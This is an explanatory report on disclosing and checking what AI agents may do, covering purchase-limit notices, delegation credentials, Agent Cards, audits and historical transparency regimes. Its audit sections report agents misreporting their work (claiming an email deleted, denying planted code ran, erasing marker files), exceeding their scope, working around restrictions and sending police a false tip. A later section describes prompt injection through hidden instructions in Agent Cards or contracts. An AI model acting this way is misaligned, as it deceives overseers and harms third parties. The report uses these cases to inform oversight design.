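But a filter that raises fewer false alarms will often miss more bad actions. Suppose cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% means the filter catches only 70% of bad actions instead of 90%. The overseer would then have to stop 77% of the correctly flagged actions, instead of 60%, to prevent as many bad actions as before. A provider that advertises a low false-alarm rate should therefore have to publish the miss rate beside it.

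### A notice for one purchase

Suppose the shop's software knows the customer's $500 limit and has put the agent's $640 order on hold. The clerk could see this:

> **This order is $140 over the customer's limit**
>
> An AI agent placed this $640 order for Ana Ruiz, who lets the agent spend up to $500 per order. The order is on hold. You can ask Ana to approve it, or cancel it now. If Ana has not approved it by 5 p.m. on Friday, our system will cancel it.

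The notice would have two buttons, "Ask Ana" and "Cancel order". It would have no button for shipping the order anyway, because only Ana can increase the agent's authority. At an ordinary reading speed, the clerk could read the whole notice in about 15 seconds, or read just the heading in two seconds and see what is wrong. The clerk wouldn't need to subtract $500 from $640 or know anything about how agents work.

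Salerno and colleagues conclude that users care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Ana's notice should therefore name the coffee machine, mention that the shop doesn't accept returns, and keep a record of her answer. It should also let her approve only this purchase, without permanently raising her limit to $640.

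Both versions describe the effect of the action rather than show the software's command, and they appear only when something is wrong. If the clerk saw Ana's limit on every order, the notice would become routine, and the shop would learn how much she was prepared to spend. It could then offer her agent a $499 machine when a $300 one would do.

### When nobody answers

Cancelling the order if Ana doesn't reply is a form of refusal by default. It protects customers who miss the notice, but it also holds up purchases they want. Penn Medicine tested a near-complete block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians responded as intended, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of the blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% of the standard alerts. After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients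 had not received a drug when they needed it, although none came to harm.

The filter example gives a rough way to compare these costs. With a 5% false-alarm rate, there are 5.5 false alarms for every real one. If nobody answers any alerts, refusal by default is worthwhile only if

loss avoided per bad action > 5.5 × cost of blocking one permitted action

If each bad purchase would cost the customer $140, refusing flagged purchases saves money on average as long as blocking a permitted one costs less than about $25. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves only 1.1 false alarms for every correct one and raises that threshold to about $127, so a more accurate filter justifies a stricter default.

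The right default also depends on how urgent the action is. An agent can wait until Friday to buy a coffee machine, but not to renew a home insurance policy that expires at midnight. For urgent actions, the notice could go to a second person the principal has named, and the default could be whichever result is easier to reverse, such as renewing the policy for a month instead of a year.

Too much friction may lead users to abandon the agent or turn off its checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some people allow every action to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Mitchell and colleagues favour deliberate friction but acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. One of their proposals is to have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, a shopping agent could ask Ana for the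 most she would pay for a coffee machine before showing her one for $480. Answering would take her a few seconds and make her less likely to treat $480 as the normal price.

### Different information for different readers

A notice of about 60 words can't include everything a deployer or regulator needs. Legal scholars have proposed giving each audience a different amount of detail. The public would get as much as possible, and only auditors, regulators or courts would see the most sensitive material.

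With a shopping agent, Ana would get the short notice when she had something to decide. A company choosing an agent for its purchasing department would get error rates for each kind of task, the tests that produced them, the uses the provider advises against, and new figures whenever the provider changed the model. A regulator could demand the logs, the test cases and the filter's code to check what the provider had told everyone else.

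The most useful figures for a deployer are how often the agent exceeds its authority without triggering an alert, and how often the filter holds up a permitted action. The provider should also break these down by group, since a good average could hide frequent mistakes with orders written in Spanish. A provider worried about exposing trade secrets or helping people cheat has little reason to withhold error rates, because a competitor can't rebuild a filter from knowing that it misses one overspend in ten. It has much more reason to withhold the filter's exact rules. If the provider announced that the filter ignored orders below $100, a dishonest shop could split a $640 charge into seven smaller ones.

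A provider that says it doesn't know its error rates has admitted that it hasn't measured them, and a deployer may reasonably choose another product.

People given a summary tend to read nothing else, so sending different documents to different people differs from putting the details behind a link. Ana's notice has to work even if she never opens the deployers' document. Deployers may have time to read 30 pages but no way of knowing whether the figures are true.

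### Testing a notice with a planted error

The European Commission lists kinds of notice that are insufficient, but a regulator could go further and require providers to prove that their notices work. Before selling an agent, the provider would recruit people like its expected users, have them supervise the agent in a simulation, and plant an action that exceeds the agent's authority. This test would show whether people enforce a limit, not just whether they can explain it, as teach-back does.

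Yan's experiment is a useful model because it measured both the share of excessive actions that people blocked and the share of required actions that they allowed. Without the second measure, a notice that scared people into refusing everything would get a perfect score. The experiment also showed that a simple test can be cheap. It collected 121 complete responses in two days and paid participants $10 each for about 11 minutes, or $1,210 in total.

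The result would depend heavily on which errors the tester planted. When Yan's participants approved each action separately, 68% blocked an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, but only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many may have been happy for the agent to make the call. If providers chose their own test cases, they would have an incentive to choose errors that people usually catch, like the lounge pass. The regulator should therefore draw the cases from a secret collection and include only actions that clearly break a limit the participant has seen.

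A single session would also make the notice look more effective than it is, since the students in the app store experiment did well on the first day and much worse three weeks later. A better test would last at least three weeks and hide a few excessive actions among hundreds of permitted ones. Vance and colleagues paid each student up to $40, in addition to course credit. At that rate, 200 participants would cost up to $8,000, which most companies that sell an agent to the public could afford. With 200 people facing one planted error each, a measured success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

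Setting the pass mark is harder. A regulator might want people to stop 80% of planted errors while refusing no more than 5% of permitted actions, but even Hossain and colleagues' best screen stopped only 76%. A more realistic rule would compare people who saw the notice with a control group that saw the same actions without it, and require an improvement of, say, 20 percentage points. That comparison would also show whether the notice made the difference or the participants were careful anyway. The regulator could still set a minimum for dangerous actions, because a notice that raised the share stopped from 10% to 30% would pass but leave most of them unstopped.

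A notice that passes the test before launch could still stop working later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that deployers plant known errors in an agent's everyday output and give supervisors who miss them a break, different work or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. Supervisors who feared for their jobs might then refuse anything unusual, which would raise the success rate but make the agent useless. A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting results for each notice instead of each employee, and by requiring the provider to redesign any notice that most people had begun to overlook.

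## Can software, registries or certifiers read declarations for us?

A shop's software can check every order against a customer's spending limit without becoming less accurate as orders accumulate. It needs the limit in machine-readable form and evidence that the customer set it. A delegation credential, the signed record of who authorised an agent and for what, can supply both.

### How a shop's software checks an agent's authority

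*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building these credentials from OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another, such as Google. Ana, the customer with the $500 limit, would log in to her identity provider and register her agent there. She would then sign a delegation token that refers to her own identity record and the agent's. The token would also record what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a shop can check whether she has withdrawn it.

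Signing uses a pair of keys. Ana's software keeps one key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the token's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the contents. If the agent or a thief changed $500 to $5,000, the signature would no longer match.

When the agent places an order, it sends the credential along. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, sets out a fixed sequence of checks for the receiving side. Ana's shop would confirm that:

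1. the signature is valid, so nobody has altered the credential
2. the shop recognises whoever issued it
3. the credential is meant for this shop
4. the agent presenting it is the one it names, which the agent proves with a secret key of its own
5. the credential has not expired and Ana has not revoked it
6. it permits this kind of action, and the order satisfies every condition attached, such as a maximum price, a period of time or a list of approved sellers
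7. the order also satisfies the shop's own rules.

The software refuses the order if any check fails, if information is missing, or if the credential contains a type of condition it doesn't recognise. Madhira's example is an insurer's agent that may settle car claims for between $500 and $5,000. A $3,200 settlement goes through, while one for $7,500 fails at the sixth check, and the software records which condition was broken.

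Ana's $640 order would fail at the same point, so the shop can refuse an unauthorised order without anyone reading anything. But the checks don't show that an authorised order is wise. A $480 coffee machine that the shop won't take back would pass all seven checks, even if Ana would hate it.

The limit also holds only if somebody enforces it. South and colleagues warn that where a restriction depends on an outside party, that party's reliability becomes a critical point of failure. A shop that skips the check makes a sale it would otherwise lose, so it isn't the ideal party to enforce Ana's limit. Her payment service has less reason to skip the check and could run it before releasing the money.

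### An order that passes one limit and fails another

A limit on each order does not cap total spending. Madhira gives the example of an agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 each, but no more than $50,000 in total within a week. If a company's purchasing agent with these limits has already spent $48,700 this week, an order for an $1,800 printer would be within the per-order limit but would bring the weekly total to $50,500, which is over the weekly limit.

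$1,800 ≤ $2,000, so the order passes the first test.

$48,700 + $1,800 = $50,500 > $50,000, so it fails the second.

With only the first limit, the agent could buy 100 of these printers, for $180,000, without once exceeding its authority.

The printer supplier can run the first test using only the order and the credential, but the second depends on what the agent has bought from everyone else. In Madhira's solution, the credential names an outside service that keeps the running total. The supplier's software queries that service before accepting the order, and refuses the order if it can't get a reliable answer.

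If two suppliers look up the total at the same moment, both may still see $48,700 and accept a $1,000 order each, which brings the week's spending to $50,700. The service could prevent this by reserving the money when it answers the first query, but then an outage at the service would stop all the company's purchases.

Another option is to divide the budget in advance. Five suppliers could each receive a weekly allowance of $10,000 and enforce it without contacting anyone. The total could not exceed $50,000, but a supplier whose allowance had run out would refuse to sell an $1,800 printer even if the other four had sold nothing.

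Madhira's scheme is a specification with worked examples. When it appeared in May, nobody had tested an implementation. Narrower payment tokens that cap a single purchase are already in use, so the per-order limit is the easier half of the scheme to adopt.

### From Ana's instructions to a rule

Someone also has to turn what the principal wants into conditions that ordinary software can apply. People prefer to give instructions in plain language, but phrases like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the instructions into precise rules for the user to review. For example, if a user lets an agent work on everything about one project except the financial folders, the model would list the folders the agent may and may not open.

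The user has to understand the rules only once, when she approves them, instead of on every order. This takes much less attention, but South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle translation errors, especially in a long list of rules. A provider could help by showing a few examples next to the rules, such as a folder the agent could open and one it couldn't.

Precise rules work best for things that software can list, such as accounts, folders and websites, and less well for open-ended tasks. "Spend no more than $500" is easy to turn into a precise rule, but "buy a machine that's worth the money" isn't, and a shop's software couldn't verify it anyway.

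A credential can also reveal too much, such as how much Ana is prepared to spend. Madhira suggests that more advanced cryptography could prove that an amount falls within the authorised range while disclosing less about the rest of the credential. South and colleagues note that an identity provider such as Google could also track which services Ana's agent uses.

### What Agent Cards and Policy Cards leave out

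Agents already have a standard way to describe themselves. A2A is an open standard that lets agents from different companies give each other work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent that accepts such work to publish an Agent Card, a file containing its name, version, web address and skills, among other things. Naming the agent's provider is optional.

This limits the card's usefulness to Ana's shop. If her agent contacts the shop's sales agent, only the sales agent needs a card. The shop's system must authenticate Ana's agent, and the standard lets the shop decide what that agent may do. Agent Cards have no standard field for a principal or a spending limit, although developers could add one as an extension. They also have no field for tasks the agent does badly, since the skills they list are things it is supposedly "likely to succeed at".

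A2A is useful for oversight because it lets an agent pause a task to request authorisation, for example before deleting something. The agent that assigned the task can pass the request on to a person, who still needs to know enough to give a sensible answer.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that contains rules instead of skills. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation, depending on who is acting, what they are acting on and under which conditions. A company might allow its agent to spend up to $500, require escalation between $500 and $2,000, and deny anything higher. The card also records exceptions, who approved them and when they end, and the evidence the company must keep.

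A program called a validator checks each card and rejects any that lacks one of ten required sections or expires before it takes effect. But a card that allows purchases of $500,000 could pass, as could one that the agent ignores. To enforce the rules, the company has to connect them to software that can block the agent's actions.

The cards and the credential therefore support different amounts of checking.

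| Statement | Where it appears | What software can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana allows orders of up to $500 | Delegation credential | The signature, expiry and revocation, and this order's price | Whether Ana understood what she approved |
| A named company provides the agent | Agent Card | Which key signed the card, if any | Whether that company is honest |
| The agent compares prices well | Agent Card | Whether anyone has altered a signed card | Whether the statement is true |
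| The agent must escalate orders above $500 | Policy Card | Whether the rule is complete and consistent | Whether the agent obeys it |

The shop can verify only the statement in the first row at the time of the order. The others are self-asserted, and a signature on a claim about price comparison shows only who made it.

### What a registry adds

Signing an Agent Card is optional, and an unsigned card is easy to fake. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developers' guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, describes an attack in which a fake card copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which others send work. Checking the signature would expose the forgery if the software knew whose key to expect. But a fraudster can publish an honest-looking card under a new name and sign it with a valid key.

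Software therefore needs a list of organisations it can trust. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to build or buy its own. Madhira proposes registries that record whether an issuer is in good standing and which kinds of credential it may issue. An insurer could then be recognised as able to grant authority to settle claims but not to certify aircraft parts. The public registry that Arbel and colleagues propose would go further by listing what each agent may do.

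A registry would let a shop reject credentials from an invented bank and let a regulator find the company behind a troublesome agent. The entry wouldn't show whether the agent compares warranties well unless the registry's operator had tested that or trusted someone else who had.

### P3P and the codes that meant nothing

Two decades of experience with websites show what can happen when software relies on sites' statements about themselves. By the mid-1990s it already seemed unrealistic to expect people to read a privacy policy on every site they visited. In 1997 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, launched a project to let browsers read the policies instead (Cranor 2012, *Necessary But Not Sufficient*). Under the resulting standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a site published its policy in a common code, and the visitor's browser compared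 it with her preferences.

The original plan also called for browsers to negotiate with websites over privacy. The consortium dropped that idea because it was complicated, companies showed little interest, and it might not have benefited consumers. It published the rest of the standard in 2002. Microsoft built P3P into Internet Explorer, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never adopted it. The working group closed in 2006 because too few companies took part.

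Internet Explorer relied on a "compact policy", a string of short codes describing what a site did with its cookies. Cookies are small files that let sites recognise returning visitors. By default, the browser blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without a compact policy or with one that didn't meet its criteria. A company that wanted its cookies accepted therefore needed a policy that met those criteria, whether or not it was accurate.

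In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Among the 100 most visited sites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. Many errors looked like honest mistakes, such as two letters in the wrong order. But thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that others had recommended as a way to get around Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. With its default settings, the browser failed to block cookies from 98% of the sites with invalid policies.

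Some policies omitted the codes for the categories of data a site collected, which under P3P's rules amounted to declaring that it collected none. Internet Explorer also ignored codes it didn't recognise. Cranor (2002) was already objecting that January to a proposed policy that would satisfy the browser but contain an extra code that "basically means 'just kidding'". Madhira's rule that software must refuse any condition it doesn't recognise would close this particular loophole.

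The true error rate was probably higher than a third. Leon and colleagues' software looked for invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so it would have passed a false policy whose codes were valid, complete and consistent. They cite earlier research that compared the full P3P policies of 21 popular websites with the sites' written privacy policies and found conflicts at every site.

Enforcement might have helped. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the Federal Trade Commission had not taken action against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy. Leon and colleagues concluded that users could not rely on such policies unless regulators acted.

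A delegation credential avoids P3P's main weakness. Under P3P, a website wrote its own policy about conduct that the browser couldn't observe, and it gained from making the policy look good. Ana has no reason to overstate her limit, and the shop can see the price of the order. P3P's weakness is a much greater concern for Agent Cards. If buyers' software started choosing agents by their listed skills, providers would have a strong incentive to list as many as possible.

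### Why a seal can attract the wrong companies

Certifiers could examine and vouch for these claims, but 134 of the websites with faulty compact policies held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, one of the best-known certifiers. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Adverse selection can explain this. A seal is worth most to companies that customers would otherwise distrust, so those companies are the most eager to apply. Suppose there are 1,000 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones. A tenth of the honest sites apply for a seal, and all of them pass. Half of the dishonest sites apply, and a lax certifier rejects only a fifth of them. The seal then appears on 100 honest sites and 40 dishonest ones, so 29% of the sites with the seal are dishonest, compared with 6% of those without it.

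If the certifier instead turned away nine dishonest applicants in ten, only five dishonest sites would get the seal. They would make up 5% of the sites with it, compared with almost 10% of the rest. In general, a seal is a good sign only if

share of honest companies that have it > share of dishonest companies that have it

In this example, the certifier has to reject more than 80% of dishonest applicants before the seal means anything good.

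A certifier that is paid by its applicants loses money by rejecting them. Suppose it charges an agent's provider $10,000. A thorough test costs $6,000 and leaves it $4,000, while a quick look at the paperwork costs $1,000 and leaves it $9,000. Customers see the same seal either way. A strict certifier may also lose applicants to a more lenient one. A certifier that misjudges an agent has already been paid, so it has less money at stake than an investment analyst, who can lose her fund's money by misreading a prospectus.

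Deployers or insurers could pay for certification instead, since they bear some of the losses when an agent goes wrong. A regulator could also assign certifiers at random, so that a provider couldn't choose a lenient one. Publishing how many applicants each certifier rejects would be cheaper, although a certifier with careful applicants would reject few of them and might look lax.

### When the consumer's own agent does the reading

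A consumer's agent could also read disclosures on her behalf. Busch argues in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (Oxford Business Law Blog, March 2026) that this weakens one of the main objections to mandated disclosure, that people receive more information than they can handle. An agent can read far more than a person can and pick out what matters to its user. One shopper might be told about a machine's repair options and another about its return policy, and the seller would not need to know anything about either shopper.

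Lawmakers could respond by relaxing disclosure duties for purchases made through agents, since an agent can also consult reviews and expert reports. Busch prefers to require more detailed information, structured for software to read. EU law has begun to do this. The Digital Services Act already requires some information in a machine-readable format, and between 2026 and 2030 many products will need a digital passport with details such as their materials and repair options. People would still need a separate short notice, because a disclosure written for software would be even harder for them to read than today's terms.

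Widespread reading by agents could revive the informed-minority hypothesis, since agents could read for far more than the 20% of buyers needed in the earlier software example. But this works only if sellers can't tell who reads. If agents identify themselves, a seller could show them fair terms and keep the harsh ones for people who shop for themselves.

How much this helps depends on how accurately agents read. GPT-4, for example, made some errors when it summarised consent forms. An imperfect agent might still be better than a person who reads nothing, but if a popular agent overlooks a certain kind of return clause, it does so for all its users. A seller could test dozens of wordings on that agent and use one it misses, much as companies learned to avoid the words that stock-trading software counted as negative.

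Consumer groups could measure this by borrowing the method of the NameDrop experiments. They could plant clauses as harsh as the one about the kidney in otherwise ordinary contracts, ask agents to report anything the user should worry about, and count how many clauses the agents missed and how many they invented. They would have to repeat the test whenever a provider changed its model.

Sellers may also try to manipulate an agent directly. Ghumare cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on Agent Cards whose descriptions contain hidden instructions. When another agent reads the card, those instructions enter its prompt, and it may follow them. A contract could similarly contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to report that returns are free. A field that accepts only a number of days leaves much less room for such instructions. A provider could also have a separate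 program that can't make purchases do the reading. This would limit the damage, but the program could still misinform the user.

Busch worries that consumers may lack the expertise to judge how well their agents perform. That makes a conflict of interest hard to detect. If the provider earns a commission from a shop, its agent could recommend that shop's $480 machine and not mention the clause that forbids returns. The user can compare the machine with others, but she probably won't notice the omission if she hasn't read the contract.

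The conflict is greatest when the document is the provider's declaration, because the agent would be reporting on its own faults. Ana could ask an agent from a different company to read it, which would cost little, but the two agents might run on the same model and miss the same things.

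## Can audits show that a declaration is true?

An agent that reads a declaration perfectly will still pass on any false statement in it. Someone has to check the declaration against the agent it describes. Such an audit can show almost conclusively what that agent is permitted to do and less conclusively what it has done, but it cannot show conclusively what it will do.

### Permissions, past actions and future behaviour

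A declaration that an agent's card allows no more than $500 per order describes a permission. An auditor can check it by reading the limit in the payment service's settings and attempting a $501 payment. If the payment fails, the declaration is true today, at least for that card.

The statement "None of this agent's 1,200 purchases last month exceeded $500" describes past actions. An auditor can check it against the payment service's records, which the agent can't alter.

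A declaration such as "This agent rarely misjudges warranties" is a prediction. Tests can only estimate the error rate under conditions similar to those tested. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The model also had internet access and ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards, so the rate for customers could differ.

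A declaration might state that an agent acts only on its owner's instructions. This is a prediction about the agent's behaviour, though it sounds like a statement of its permissions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found that their agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The owners had not authorised this, but nothing in the software prevented it.

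The auditor should therefore ask what would stop the agent if it tried to break the limit. If the payment service would refuse the order, she can check a setting. If the only obstacle is a sentence in the agent's instructions, she has to test how often the agent obeys it. Nannini and colleagues list restricting an agent's privileges by means outside the language model as one of the main compliance challenges for providers. Such restrictions would also make providers' declarations easier to audit.

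### When agents misreport their own work

The easiest way to learn what an agent did is to read its own report, but these reports can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands. One researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email software and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the email company's website and found the message still there.

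In several other cases, agents reported a task complete when the system's state contradicted them. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their study can't show how often this happens.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) counts how often agents mentioned a security problem in their final reports. Module shadowing means planting a file under the name of a software component, so that a program loads the planted file instead. Agents ran the planted code in 62 trials. Their final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of these (21%), and three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The final reports therefore gave users an accurate warning in at most ten of the 62 trials.

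Inspecting the agent's files afterwards wasn't reliable either. The planted code left a marker file when it ran, but one agent deleted the marker and another overwrote it with a summary of its task. The researchers could reconstruct what happened only because a separate system had logged every change. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

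A log must therefore record the event, not the agent's description of it. If Ash had written "email deleted" in a log, the entry would have been as wrong as Ash's report. The email company's own record would have correctly shown which messages remained in the mailbox.

### Records that nobody checked in time

Even a good log is useful only if someone searches the relevant part of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions by Claude models on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data access, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

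In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July. It had been marked as spam and never reached an investigator, and the police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

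An audit of the model's permissions might not have prevented the false tip described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The article quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they did forbid it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. A declaration listing those limits would have been accurate, and an auditor who compared it with the instructions would have approved it. Auditors should also ask which harmful actions the listed limits still allow.

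An audit can easily miss part of the record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

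The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search was much more thorough than most deployers could manage. But the reviewer was also a Claude model, so it might overlook the same things as the models it was reviewing.

### Why a true declaration goes stale

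A declaration describes an agent at one moment, and agents change often. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the agent may misread warranties more often, even though its permissions stay the same. If a deployer connects an invoice agent to an email account, a statement that the agent can't send email becomes false. New instructions, such as to prefer a certain supplier, can change what an agent buys without any new model or tool.

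Agents can sometimes change their own instructions too. Shapira and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores an agent's instructions in text files and lets the agent edit them. Other people may also be able to change an agent's instructions. One agent in the study, Ash, followed a "constitution", and a researcher who didn't own Ash added a list of banned members to it. When she asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the group's chat server. An auditor who had read the constitution before she edited it would have approved different rules.

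Under the EU AI Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Nannini and colleagues point out that such a modification is hard to distinguish from adaptation the provider anticipated. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An auditor could use the inventory to detect a stale declaration, because any logged action missing from it must come from something the provider overlooked or somebody added later.

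Software could also detect some changes as they happen. The declaration could list the model version, tools and instruction files that the auditor examined, with a digital fingerprint of each file (a short code calculated from its contents). Any edit to a file would change its fingerprint, and a shop's software could then treat the declaration as out of date, even if the edit only corrected a spelling mistake. Including the agent's memory would make the declaration expire almost every day, but if it were left out, the software would miss whatever the agent had learned since the audit.

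### Three gaps in transparency laws

A law can require a disclosure without ensuring that anyone checks it. Shen and colleagues studied laws on AI training data and found three gaps between the laws' aims and their likely results.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law requires and what it would have to require to achieve its purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish whether their training data include personal information, but it doesn't give people a way to query the data for their own information. A law on agents would have the same problem if it required a statement of "limits" but let providers leave out the tasks their agents do badly.

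The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is accurate. American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, have had this gap. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

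AB 2013 has even weaker provisions for checking and enforcement. It names no agency to enforce it and doesn't mention audits. Violations would probably carry penalties of up to $2,500 each under another California law. OpenAI and Google responded with short, general descriptions of their data, and Anthropic gave a more detailed one. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law.

Even a useful and true disclosure may leave an impact gap, because it may not change anyone's conduct for the better. A buyer who dislikes how one company gathers its data may find that every competitor does the same. Companies may also respond in ways lawmakers didn't want. After the United States required labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. Agent providers could likewise warn that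 every task might go wrong, and an audit would find nothing false in the declaration.

### Privacy labels and hiring tools

Apple requires app developers to publish a short label stating what data their apps collect. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues recorded the internet traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps and compared it with the labels. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their labels didn't declare. The researchers opened each app without using it further, so they would have missed anything it sent only after someone logged in or made a purchase.

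*See No Evil* (2023), a Mozilla Foundation report, compared the privacy labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Comparing documents takes less work than recording the data apps send, but it can't show which of two conflicting statements is false. It would also miss a false statement that a company made in both places. An auditor of agents could use such comparisons to decide which agents to test, but would still have to test them to find out whether a declaration is true.

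New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, goes further by requiring an audit of the software's results. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. The employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. For example, if it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8.

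For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer that published nothing might therefore have no such tool, have decided that the law didn't apply, or be ignoring the law. An employer with bad audit results also had a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because a rejected applicant could use those results in a lawsuit.

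The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that New York City's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, so they are unlikely to complain about it.

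A law on agents could avoid some of this ambiguity by requiring a statement from every deployer in the industries it covers, including those that believe they are exempt. An auditor could then check a statement such as "We use no agent that makes purchases." If a deployer published nothing, the regulator would know at once that it had broken the law.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Audits required by law can still be false if the auditor depends on the audited company for work, as certifiers of website privacy did. This was a problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where plants with the potential to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants.

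About half of the plants kept the existing system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also did back-checks, in which they repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

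Plants under the new system also reduced emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. The experiment is therefore unusually strong evidence that better audits can change conduct as well as reports. However, it changed several things at once, including random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

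A regulator could copy this for agents by collecting a fee from each provider, assigning a testing company at random and having another company repeat some of the tests. Testing an agent again would cost much less than visiting a chimney again. But an agent may answer the same question differently each time, so the companies would have to compare error rates rather than individual results. If the first company reported that an agent misread two warranties in 100 and the second found that it misread 15 in 100, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Few providers have published any third-party testing, so the process would be new to most of them.

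### How many actions to check

Even an honest auditor usually can't examine everything an agent does. Suppose 1% of its actions breach a declared limit, and she draws actions at random from the whole record. Each has a 99% chance of being fine, so the chance that all *n* of them are fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 299 actions, this comes to just over 95%. The number increases almost in proportion as breaches become rarer.

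| Share of actions that breach the limit | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the auditor finds no breach among 299 sampled actions, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the agent's actions breach the limit. An agent that takes 400 actions a day could still breach it almost four times a day. Her conclusion also applies only to the version she sampled, so a provider that updated its agent every week would need 52 such samples a year, or 15,548 actions.

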